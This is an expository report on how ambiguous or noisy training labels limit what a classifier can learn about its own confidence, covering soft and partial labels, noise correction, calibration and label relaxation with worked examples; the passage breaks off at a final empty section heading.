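# Uncertainty from ambiguous labels: how imperfectly labelled training data limits what a model can know about its own confidence

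## What an ambiguous label is and what a model's confidence means

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of categories. It learns from inputs paired with labels, and it usually gives every category a probability, which users read as the model's confidence. Standard training treats each label as the only correct answer, but this assumption is often wrong. Annotators misclick or disagree, some inputs have no single answer, and sometimes an annotator can only narrow the choice down. *Label ambiguity* means that a training label does not determine which answer, or which distribution over answers, is right for its input. It limits what a model can learn about how confident it should be, and the usual estimates of confidence do not always reflect this limit.

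### One image, five labels

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, each labelled as one of ten things, such as a cat, a dog or a ship. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked people on a crowdsourcing site to reclassify its 10,000 test images, and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The annotators disagreed strongly about some images. *Human-in-the-loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces four of these, officially labelled boat, frog, cat and deer. If some people see a dog in the cat image, its label could reach a training set in at least five forms.

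A hurried annotator may have clicked "frog" by mistake. The record then holds a single wrong label that looks the same as a correct one.

Ten people may label the same example, seven as "cat" and three as "dog". Dataset makers tend to keep the majority answer and drop the rest before training starts. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) points out that unanimous agreement and substantial disagreement can then produce the same label.

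An annotator who can make out only a small furry animal might prefer to answer "cat or dog". This answer is a *partial label*, also called a superset label, which is a set of candidates of which exactly one is correct.

A *soft label* gives a single probability distribution as the training target, such as 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The numbers may come from vote shares, another model's predictions, or label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little probability from the recorded class to the others. A soft label does not show how reliable the 0.7 is, because 7 votes out of 10 and 700 out of 1,000 give the same target.

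The last form is a statement such as "at least 70% probability of cat", an example from Wang and Chau. It is similar to the soft label but less specific, because the remaining 30% can be divided in any way among the classes, including cat. The label is therefore a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, containing every distribution that gives cat a probability of 0.7 or more. Both the soft label above and plain "cat" belong to this set.

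A *label source* is whatever produced a label, such as an annotator, a pool of annotators, a guideline, a rule or another model. More careful labelling reduces mistakes but does not remove all ambiguity. ImageNet, a large image collection, has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and Gala uses such pairs in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* to show that class definitions can cause ambiguity. The wording of the task can also cause it. ImageNet annotators gave significantly different answers when asked to pick out the images that show a given class than when asked to pick the class for a given image. Gala arranges labels on a spectrum from plainly correct to unacceptably wrong, with labels that are one of several valid interpretations and labels that are wrong but unsurprising in between.

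Labels can also be ambiguous in language tasks, where image quality plays no part. In one task, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Hechinger and colleagues give the example of "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", followed by "The woman is sewing". Of 100 annotators, 35 chose entailment, 34 contradiction and 31 neither, presumably because some used the word "sewing" more loosely than others. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) calls this ambiguity semantic, unlike the perceptual ambiguity in CIFAR-10, because reasonable readers can bring different assumptions to the same pair of sentences.

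### What a classifier's probabilities refer to

The *conditional label distribution*, written p(y|x), is the probability of each label y for a given input x. For the cat picture it might be 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for everything else. The 0.7 could mean that 70% of the animals that could have produced these pixels are cats, or that 70% of the annotators one might have asked would answer "cat". *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) explicitly uses the second meaning. It gives each annotator a personal distribution over labels and treats p(y|x) as the weighted average over the pool. Peterson and colleagues use the distribution of human answers as a stand-in for the distribution in the world, which is reasonable for small photographs of animals but would fail wherever annotators share the same mistake.

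A neural-network classifier ends in a step that turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights so as to lower a penalty, usually the *cross-entropy*:

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k)

Here q(k) is the target probability of class k, p(k) is the probability the network gives it, and the sum runs over all classes. With a single hard label, q is 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the recorded class.

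If the target is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, a prediction of (0.7, 0.3) has a cross-entropy loss of 0.611, using natural logarithms. An even prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.693, and an overconfident one of (0.99, 0.01) has a loss of 1.389. No prediction has a lower loss than one that matches the target. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The same holds on average when the labels arrive one at a time. If 70% of similar-looking images are labelled "cat" and 30% "dog", the average penalty is lowest at (0.7, 0.3). With enough capacity and examples, a network's output therefore tends towards the label frequencies among inputs it cannot tell apart. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) interprets the output as the probability that the prediction is correct. This holds only to the extent that the labels are correct.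 If all the animals were cats and a careless source labelled 30% of them "dog", the network would still end up at 0.7 for "cat".

When dataset makers replace the votes on each image with the winning label, they change what the network learns. Its best prediction for "cat" becomes the probability that "cat" wins the vote, which may be close to 1 even when p(y|x) is 0.7. Peterson and colleagues note that training on majority labels is optimal only if p(y|x) is zero for every class except the winner.

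### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure between the two as before a coin toss. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no book would help them predict the toss.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread of outcomes that would remain even if one knew p(y|x) exactly, as with a coin toss. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about p(y|x) itself, which further knowledge could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a weather forecaster to show that the two can differ. The forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day may estimate it at 20% but have little confidence in that figure because data are lacking. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper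 on adjusting both kinds of uncertainty together, concludes that a classifier has no epistemic uncertainty left when p(y|x) is known exactly, even if several classes keep some probability. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* likewise assigns zero error to a correct forecast of an evenly split pool.

Textbooks trace epistemic uncertainty mainly to scarce data. Valdenegro-Toro imagines a training set with 100 dogs and a single cat. The model classifies dogs well but fails on many cats, and adding more photographs of cats fixes the problem. If the true share of "cat" answers for some kind of image is 0.7, an estimate of that share has a standard error of about 0.145 with ten independent labels and about 0.0145 with a thousand. As in an opinion poll, this epistemic part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. The aleatoric part does not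 shrink, because annotators will still answer "dog" three times in ten.

This argument holds only if the labels are drawn from the distribution one wants to know. A thousand labels that all read "cat or dog" do not reduce uncertainty about the choice between cat and dog.

Aleatoric uncertainty is often defined as "irreducible", but whether a given uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what one is prepared to change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement per item and separate cleanly when it has two. Gala points out that, for labels, more samples do not help while the labelling process stays fixed, but a less noisy sensor or more meticulous annotators might.

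### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction. Of all the images that a calibrated model calls "cat" with 70% confidence, 70% should be cats. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. If a model gets 80 of 100 predictions right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60%, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.05.

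Calibration is weaker than it sounds because it is a property of groups of predictions, not of individual ones. If a set of perfectly clear photographs is half cats and half dogs, a model that gives "cat" a 50% probability every time is perfectly calibrated, yet it has learned nothing about any of the images. Measuring calibration also requires knowing the correct answers, which is a problem when the test labels are as ambiguous as the training labels.

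### Ensembles and the mutual information estimate

A single prediction of (0.5, 0.5) does not show how well founded it is. To judge that, we also need some indication of which distributions over labels are plausible.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has fixed numbers. Bayes' rule starts from a prior distribution and shifts probability towards weight settings that fit the training data. The network's prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings, each weighted by its setting's probability. With millions of weights, nobody can compute this average exactly, so practitioners draw a sample of settings and average over their predictions.

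A *deep ensemble* achieves a similar effect by training the same network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and averaging the outputs. Ensembles normally have five to ten members, because each requires a full training run. The members should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where data are sparse, so practitioners treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In Valdenegro-Toro's comparison on small synthetic datasets, the ensemble's uncertainty fell clearly as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. But the uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout, which samples by randomly switching off parts of one network, hardly changed in the regression test.

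To put a number on the disagreement one needs *entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k), which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. (The formula works for votes too. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) treats vote shares as probabilities and uses their entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as its measure of human disagreement.) Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard decomposition. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction stands for total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' own predictions stands for the aleatoric part, and the difference is the *mutual information estimate* of the epistemic part:

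I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Three ensembles, each with two members choosing between cat and dog, show how it behaves. The figures use natural logarithms (ln 2 ≈ 0.693).

| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
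| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A user sees the same 50% in all three rows. In the top row, the members are each certain but disagree with one another, so the estimate reaches ln 2, its maximum for two classes. In the bottom row, the members agree that both classes are equally likely, so the estimate is zero.

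Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that the result only estimates how much entropy unlimited further data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly off. Researchers disagree about whether the result measures ignorance at all. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) describes one school that treats the top row as maximal epistemic uncertainty and another that treats it as close to none.

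### Three meanings of 50%

Suppose a model gives an image 50% for cat and 50% for dog. The training data may have contained thousands of similar images, each labelled by a different annotator, with the labels evenly split. In that case, annotators from that pool really are about evenly divided on such images. Or the data may have contained only six similar images, three with each label, and the true share of annotators who would say "cat" could be almost anything. An ensemble might distinguish the two cases, because its members can disagree more when there are few examples.

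But there may also have been thousands of similar images, all labelled "cat or dog", which the training code turned into the target (0.5, 0.5). The cross-entropy is then lowest at exactly 50%, so every member of the ensemble moves toward that prediction and the mutual information estimate goes to zero, just as it does for the real toss-up. Yet every one of those animals may have been a cat. By the definitions above, this uncertainty is epistemic because a better photograph could resolve it, but a shortage of data did not cause it and more labels of the same kind will not reduce it. Wang and Chau locate the problem in the training targets. They argue that repeated fitting captures how fitted models vary, but does not by itself recover the plausible distributions discarded when the targets were fixed.

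Researchers hold four views of what label ambiguity is, and each calls for a different way to represent what an ambiguous label leaves open. Some see it as noise. They assume that a correct label existed and a random process corrupted it, so they estimate how often each class turns into each other class and correct for that. Wang and Chau see it as missing knowledge. In their view, a label rules out some distributions, and both the training target and the prediction should keep all the others. Peterson and colleagues treat the label distribution as something to measure by asking many people about the same input. Hechinger and colleagues, who follow the computational linguist Barbara Plank here, drop the assumption that each input has one true label and accept that disagreement between annotators may be perfectly reasonable.

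## The view that label ambiguity is noise

Researchers who treat label ambiguity as noise use *label noise* to mean the random process that corrupts correct labels. On their view, a classifier needs only one probability distribution per input, with no separate representation of ambiguity.

### The case for a single distribution

On this account, a recorded label is one random draw from the labels that the input could have received. Training on many draws moves the network's output towards the distribution they came from. The output probability ends up near 1 for images that nearly everyone labels the same way and is spread over several labels for images that divide annotators, and nobody has to mark the ambiguous images in advance.

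Many decisions also require only a single distribution. Suppose a photo service can file an image automatically or pay someone to check it. A check costs 2 units and a wrong filing costs 10, so the service should pay for a check whenever the chance of error is above 20%. If the probability of "cat" is 0.7, filing the image under "cat" has an expected cost of 3, so checking is cheaper, whether the 0.7 comes from ten votes or ten thousand.

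Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes list annotator disagreement and incorrect labels under data uncertainty, another name for aleatoric uncertainty. Their example is measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading differs slightly because the markings never line up with the edge in quite the same way, and taking more readings does not make each one less noisy.

### Uniform, class-dependent and input-dependent noise

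Under *uniform noise*, every label has the same chance η of being wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this kind does little harm when there are two classes. Suppose a classifier is wrong about the true label in a fraction e of cases. It disagrees with the recorded label either when the label is intact and the classifier is wrong, or when the label is flipped and the classifier is right:

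disagreement = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e

With 20% noise, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 23% and 26% of the recorded labels. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, as it would at any noise rate η below one half, but the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, so telling the two apart takes more data. Diochnos gives a bound from Angluin and Laird, who introduced this noise model in 1988. In that bound, the number of examples that suffices grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is a factor of 25 at 40% noise.

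Uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers but distorts the probabilities. If an image has a true probability of 0.95 for "cat", 20% noise lowers the share of "cat" labels to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. A network that learns this share perfectly will choose the right class but be underconfident.

Under *class-dependent noise*, the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class. Annotators who know little about dogs might label many huskies as wolves but few wolves as huskies. With two classes, theorists usually require only that the two error rates add up to less than 1, so one can be above one half.

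*Input-dependent noise* lets the error rate vary from one input to the next. It is the most realistic kind for human annotators, who mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. Diochnos describes two versions. Massart noise keeps every input's error rate under a fixed limit below one half. Tsybakov noise lets the rate come arbitrarily close to one half if inputs with such high rates are rare enough.

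### Correcting for known noise

If the noise depends only on the class and its rates are known, one can undo its effect on the probabilities. The rates go into a *transition matrix* T, a table of the probabilities that each true class is recorded as each other class. Suppose a label source is careful with cats but often mistakes dogs for cats:

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog |
|---|---|---|
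| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The distribution of recorded labels then follows from the true one:

recorded distribution = Tᵀ × true distribution

The superscript marks the transpose of T, which swaps its rows and columns so that each recorded class collects contributions from every true class. If an image's true distribution is 0.4 cat and 0.6 dog, its recorded share of "cat" is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. The noise has reversed the majority, and an uncorrected network will learn to classify the image as a cat. In this example the recorded share of "cat" is always 0.4 plus half the true share, so anyone who knows T can recover the true share as (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.4.

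Reversals like this one happen only when the image was uncertain to begin with, so correction matters most for ambiguous images. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, point out that most earlier theory assumed each input has one certain class. Under that assumption, the correct label remains the most common one as long as the source records each class correctly more often than it mistakes that class for any single other class.

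In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues built the correction into training in two ways. In *forward correction*, the network's output represents the true distribution, and the training code multiplies it by Tᵀ before comparing it with the recorded label. In the example, the network's best output for the image is 0.4 for "cat", because the multiplication turns 0.4 into 0.6, which matches the records.

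*Backward correction* changes the loss instead, using the inverse of T. For an example recorded as "cat", the corrected loss is 1.2 times the loss for cat minus 0.2 times the loss for dog, and for one recorded as "dog", it is 1.8 times the loss for dog minus 0.8 times the loss for cat. A true cat is recorded as "cat" nine times in ten and as "dog" one time in ten, so its corrected loss is, on average, exactly the loss for cat.

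Patrini and colleagues proved that, on average over the noise, both corrections have the same best solution as training on clean labels. The proofs require that T has an inverse. T has no inverse if, for example, the source answers "cat" 60% of the time whatever the animal is, because such labels contain no information about the class. Forward correction did better in their experiments. Backward correction has negative weights, which let the loss fall without limit and make training unstable. Both corrections need T, which practitioners usually have to estimate under further assumptions.

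### One method for noisy, partial and missing labels

A transition matrix describes wrong labels, but training sets also contain sets of candidate labels and unlabelled inputs. *Imprecise Label Learning* (Chen, Shah and colleagues, 2023) handles all three with one procedure, which treats the true label as a hidden variable and whatever the training set records as evidence about it.

The procedure, *expectation-maximisation*, alternates between two steps. The first combines the network's current prediction with the recorded evidence to get a probability for each possible true label. The second trains the network with these probabilities as soft labels.

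Suppose the network currently gives an image a probability of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for frog. The next target depends on what the training set records for that image. The last row assumes a label source that is right 80% of the time and gives each wrong class 10% of the time.

| Recorded information | Next target (cat, dog, frog) |
|---|---|
| "Cat", known to be correct | (1, 0, 0) |
| "Cat or dog" | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
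| Nothing | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| "Dog", from the noisy source | (0.161, 0.774, 0.065) |

For the partial label, the procedure drops the frog and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to one. For the noisy label, it multiplies each animal's probability by the chance that the animal would be labelled "dog", and then rescales. Chen and colleagues learn the noise rates together with the network, though they acknowledge that their noise model is unidentifiable, meaning the data do not determine it uniquely.

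The method reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% random label noise, against 65.8% for ordinary cross-entropy training. It reached 95.9% when each wrong class had a 50% chance of joining the candidate set. But accuracy dropped to 38.2% when candidate sets this large were combined with 30% noise and only 1,000 labelled images.

These figures all measure accuracy, so they do not show whether the probabilities are right, and with partial labels there is reason to doubt that they are. Suppose every image of some kind is labelled "cat or dog" and the network starts at 0.7 and 0.3. These probabilities already add up to one over the two candidates, so the next target is again 0.7 and 0.3. A network that starts at 0.2 and 0.8 also stays there. The procedure needs other evidence to move away from its starting point, such as similar images labelled "cat or frog". The benchmark had plenty of this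 evidence because Chen and colleagues added the wrong candidates at random.

### Training on human label distributions

If a label is a random draw, one can also collect many labels for each image and train on their distribution. Peterson and colleagues did this in 2019 with CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgments on the CIFAR-10 test images. They chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, since people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects.

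Each of 2,571 participants sorted 200 images, 20 from each category, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. Peterson and colleagues shuffled the label positions between participants and showed an obvious image on every twentieth trial as an attention check. They excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. Each image received 47 to 63 judgments.

They then trained eight types of image classifier on the vote shares, and trained the same eight on the official single labels as a control. They trained each network on 9,000 of the 10,000 images and averaged the results over ten runs with different held-out portions. They tested the networks on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's usual training set and on collections that resembled it less and less. The most distant, ImageNet-Far, included zebras in the horse class and gazelles in the deer class.

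| Test set | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by one or two points, but cross-entropy fell by 29% and 38%. The networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

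In the same paper, Peterson and colleagues also directly tested the idea of labels as random draws. They took networks already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and trained them further, either on the vote shares or on single labels drawn afresh from the votes each time an image came up. For all eight types of network, the two versions differed by at most 0.01 in cross-entropy against the human votes on held-out images. Their scores lay between 0.26 and 0.35, while further training on the official labels gave 0.42 to 0.65. A network can thus learn the whole distribution from single labels, provided that it sees enough of them for each image.

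CIFAR-10H is still in use. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses it only to test whether networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, and not on the human votes, match human uncertainty.

However, collecting 50 votes in the 2019 comparison also corrected official labels that were wrong, so some of the gain may come from better majority labels rather than from the softness. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to relabel parts of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images a neural network made by blending two digits and whose labels came from another model. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

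The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones. Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the full distributions of human labels. On images that people disagreed about, replacing majority labels with distributions raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.9 points for MNIST and 4.4 to 6.3 points for the synthetic digits, so soft labels help apart from any gain due to the new majority labels.

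The effect on the probabilities was larger. The next table gives the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, on the disputed images. The divergence is how much higher the network's cross-entropy is than that of a perfect forecast of the human votes, so zero is best.

| Training target | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.214 | 1.612 |
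| New majority labels | 1.661 | 0.905 |
| Human distributions | 0.669 | 0.479 |

Six careful answers per image were enough for these gains. The model-made labels did badly by comparison. A LeNet trained on them scored 88% on disputed synthetic digits when the test labels came from the same source, but 56% when they came from people. Its probabilities described its label source well, but that source's labels differed from people's.

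### Memorised labels

The claim that ambiguity shows up as softer probabilities assumes that the network averages labels. Most training sets have one label per image, so a network can average only by treating similar images alike. Large networks can instead memorise each image's label, even when it is wrong.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a network grows more confident in the recorded label, even when the predicted class stays the same. Raising that label's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) attributes part of modern networks' overconfidence to their ability to overfit the loss without overfitting the classification error. Adjusting the confidence afterwards on held-out examples may not fix this if those examples also have noisy labels. Penso finds such adjustments more sensitive to label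 noise than training itself.

Forward correction did not prevent the damage even when Feng and colleagues gave it the exact transition matrix, on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose early in training, while the networks were learning general patterns, then collapsed and ended no higher than it did without correction.

The cat-and-dog matrix above shows why. For an image recorded once, as "dog", the corrected loss is −log(0.1 × p(cat) + 0.6 × p(dog)). Predicting the true distribution, 0.4 cat and 0.6 dog, gives a loss of 0.916, but predicting "dog" with certainty gives 0.511, the lowest possible value. For an image recorded as "cat", the loss is lowest when the network predicts "cat" with certainty. The correction works only when the network has to fit many labels for the same input, or for inputs it cannot tell apart. If each image has only one label and the network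 can tell the images apart, the corrected network memorises the recorded labels just as an uncorrected one would.

Feng and colleagues analyse this end state by imagining a training set with exactly one label for every possible input. Confidence then goes to 1 everywhere, and the expected calibration error equals the error rate, so a network that is wrong on 20% of inputs has a calibration error of 0.2. This is an extreme case, because real training sets have gaps and training usually stops earlier, but long training leads towards it.

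Soft labels from several votes offer some protection, because a network that memorises a target of 0.7 still outputs 0.7. But Pavlovic and colleagues kept their networks small to avoid memorisation, so their results do not establish how much soft labels would protect large networks.

### Two votes in three, or 200 in 300

The main objection to the noise view is that a soft label leaves out the number of votes behind it. An image with two votes out of three for a class and an image with 200 out of 300 both get a label of 0.67, although the standard error of the share is about 0.27 with three votes and 0.027 with 300. A network that fits both labels perfectly will assign the two images the same confidence.

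Defenders of the view can reply that this is ordinary sampling error, which standard statistical tools can handle. If the dataset stores the number of votes along with the shares, multiplying each image's loss by its number of votes is equivalent to training on every vote separately, so 300 votes count a hundred times as much as three. One can also keep a distribution over the unknown share. If all shares are assumed equally likely at the start, two votes in three give a mean of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, while 200 in 300 give a mean of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.027.

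This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the claim that one distribution per input is enough. The photo service can ignore the standard deviation when deciding whether to file an image, but not when deciding whether three more votes would be worth buying.

The reply also assumes that the votes are independent draws from the distribution one wants to know. Valdenegro-Toro similarly argues that averaging many ruler readings may reduce the error, but only under assumptions about how the errors behave, and that the average is not guaranteed to be close to the table's true length. Pavlovic and colleagues mention a digit that its writer meant as a 7 but most other people may read as a 1. Three hundred votes would precisely measure the share of readers who see a 1, but would not show that the writer meant a 7.

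## The view that label ambiguity is missing knowledge

An annotator who cannot tell whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7 can label it "1 or 7". The usual way of training requires turning this label into probabilities for the two digits, which the annotator did not supply. Researchers who treat label ambiguity as missing knowledge prefer to keep the label as a set.

### The case for sets

The standard way to turn "cat or dog" into one distribution is to give each animal a probability of 0.5. In *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, Couso and Dubois (2014) trace this practice to Laplace, who proposed in the early nineteenth century that equally possible outcomes should count as equally probable. They object that the resulting probabilities depend on how the classes are divided. Suppose an annotator narrows an image down to "cat, husky or wolf". An even split gives cat a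 probability of 1/3. If the dataset maker then merges huskies and wolves into a single class, "canine", the same answer becomes "cat or canine", and an even split gives cat 1/2, even though nobody has learned anything new about the image. Keeping the answer as a set leaves the probability of "cat" open before and after the merger.

The instability arises because the class probabilities must add up to one. A distribution therefore has to divide the probability of "cat or dog" between cat and dog, even if the evidence gives no basis for the split. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) criticise Bayesian methods in particular for this in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*. They concede that a hierarchical Bayesian model, which puts a distribution over the possible distributions, can represent ignorance, but they think it takes too much computation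 for large problems.

Statistics are still possible when a label is a set of possible classes. Suppose annotators label 100 similar images, 50 as "cat", 20 as "dog" and 30 as "cat or dog", and none of these labels is wrong. If all 30 ambiguous images show dogs, 50% of the images show cats, and if all 30 show cats, 80% do. The statistician Arthur Dempster called such limits the lower and upper probability. Splitting the 30 images evenly would give 65%, but the labels don't support that figure any more than 55% or 75%.

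A Bayesian can reply that 65% is a fair price for a bet on the next cat, and that anyone who has to act needs such a number. Couso and Dubois answer that people do not decide this way when they are partly ignorant, and cite experiments on the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. But these experiments are evidence about human behaviour, which a classifier need not copy, so the instability is the better argument.

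### Two readings of a set

The set {English, French} can list the languages a person speaks, in which case the whole set is the answer. It can also list the languages an observer hasn't ruled out as a person's only native language, in which case exactly one member is the answer and the set would shrink if the observer learned more. Couso and Dubois call the first kind of set *ontic* and the second *epistemic*. A photograph of a cat beside a dog may correctly have the label {cat, dog} in the ontic sense, but the partial labels in this report are epistemic.

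Confusing the two readings leads to wrong statistics. Suppose a survey records two people's ages as "between 20 and 30". If the intervals are the data, they are identical and their variance is zero. If each interval hides an exact age, the variance of the ages could be anything from 0, if both people are the same age, to 25, if one is 20 and the other 30. Similarly, a thousand images labelled {cat, dog} all have the same true label on the ontic reading, but on the epistemic reading they could all be cats or an even mixture of cats and dogs.

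Imprecise data can also mislead about how variables are related. In an example from Couso and Dubois, an airport knows its passengers' nationalities but records every height as between 90 and 250 centimetres. Because these height records never vary, they are statistically independent of nationality, even though the passengers' actual heights may well depend on it.

The choice of reading does not always change the result. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, shows that the two readings give the same answer when one tests interval data for stochastic dominance, meaning that one group's values tend to be higher than another's.

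### Choosing the candidate that fits best

To train on candidate sets, a method needs some way to score a single prediction against several possible labels. Hüllermeier and Cheng, in *Superset Learning Based on Generalized Loss Minimization*, start from a two-step account of the data. One process produces a precise label, and another hides it among further candidates. For lack of better knowledge, they assume that every set containing the true label is equally likely to appear. The model that best explains the data is then the one with the lowest loss after it has been allowed the most favourable candidate for each example:

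L*(Y, prediction) = the smallest L(y, prediction) for any candidate y in Y

Suppose a network assigns an image probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for frog, and the label is "dog or frog". The loss is 1.204 if the animal is a dog and 1.609 if it is a frog. The method uses the smaller loss and treats the image as a dog for now. The expectation-maximisation procedure that Chen and colleagues use would instead split the target into 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for frog.

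The choice can be good because the other training examples constrain the model. Hüllermeier and Cheng illustrate this with points on a plane, each labelled "positive", "negative" or "positive or negative". If the model can separate the classes only with a straight line, the clearly labelled points nearly determine the line, and some ambiguous points fall clearly on the positive side. If the model can also use a curve, some acceptable curves put those points on the positive side and others put them on the negative side. An assumption about the shape of the boundary therefore resolves the ambiguity. Large neural networks can represent almost any boundary, so this assumption helps them less.

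The method also discards the ambiguity once it has chosen a label. If images always have the label "cat or dog" and a network starts with a probability of 0.7 for "cat", the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.357, and it keeps falling as that probability rises to 1. A network that starts at 0.2 for "cat" moves towards certainty in "dog" instead. Expectation-maximisation would have left both networks where they started, but this method turns an ambiguous label into a confident answer that depends on the random starting weights. Training several networks might expose the problem, since some could settle on "cat" and others on "dog".

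### Relaxing a label instead of smoothing it

Hüllermeier and Cheng point out that a candidate set restricts the label of one particular image, not the distribution p(y|x). The candidate set for a blurred photograph may contain only cat and dog, even though one in ten animals that look like this is a frog. A *credal label*, by contrast, restricts the distribution.

One of the simplest credal labels arose as an alternative to label smoothing. With three classes and a smoothing factor of 0.3, smoothing replaces the label "cat" with the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, show that this is equivalent to adding uniform noise to the labels, but also related to loss corrections for label noise. Lienen and Hüllermeier, in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, object that the new target is nearly as arbitrary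 as the old one. It is unlikely to match the true distribution, and training on it penalises a network for giving cat a probability of 0.95 even when 0.95 is closer to the truth than 0.8.

They propose *label relaxation*, which replaces the label with the set of all distributions that give the other classes at most α in total. With α = 0.3, the set contains every distribution with at least 0.7 on cat, as in the statement "at least 70% probability of cat". Any prediction inside the set has zero loss, so training does not push a network that gives cat 0.75 towards 0.99. For a prediction outside it, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nearest member of the set. That member gives cat exactly 0.7 and divides the other 0.3 in the proportions that the network already predicts. For a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it is (0.7, 0.225, 0.075), and the loss is about 0.022. Using the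 nearest member is best-case learning again, with distributions as the candidates instead of classes.

Lienen and Hüllermeier compared the two techniques on CIFAR-100 with three types of network, tuning each for a low calibration error:

| Network | Calibration error, smoothing | Calibration error, relaxation | Accuracy, smoothing | Accuracy, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.085 | 0.046 | 71.1% | 70.3% |
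| ResNet56 | 0.053 | 0.017 | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| DenseNet | 0.077 | 0.085 | 70.4% | 70.3% |

Relaxation clearly improved calibration for two of the networks, with little loss of accuracy. The set makes the training target less arbitrary, but the trained network still outputs one distribution per image, so a user who sees 0.75 for cat cannot tell whether the labels supported that figure specifically or were only consistent with it.

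### Fuzzy labels and belief functions

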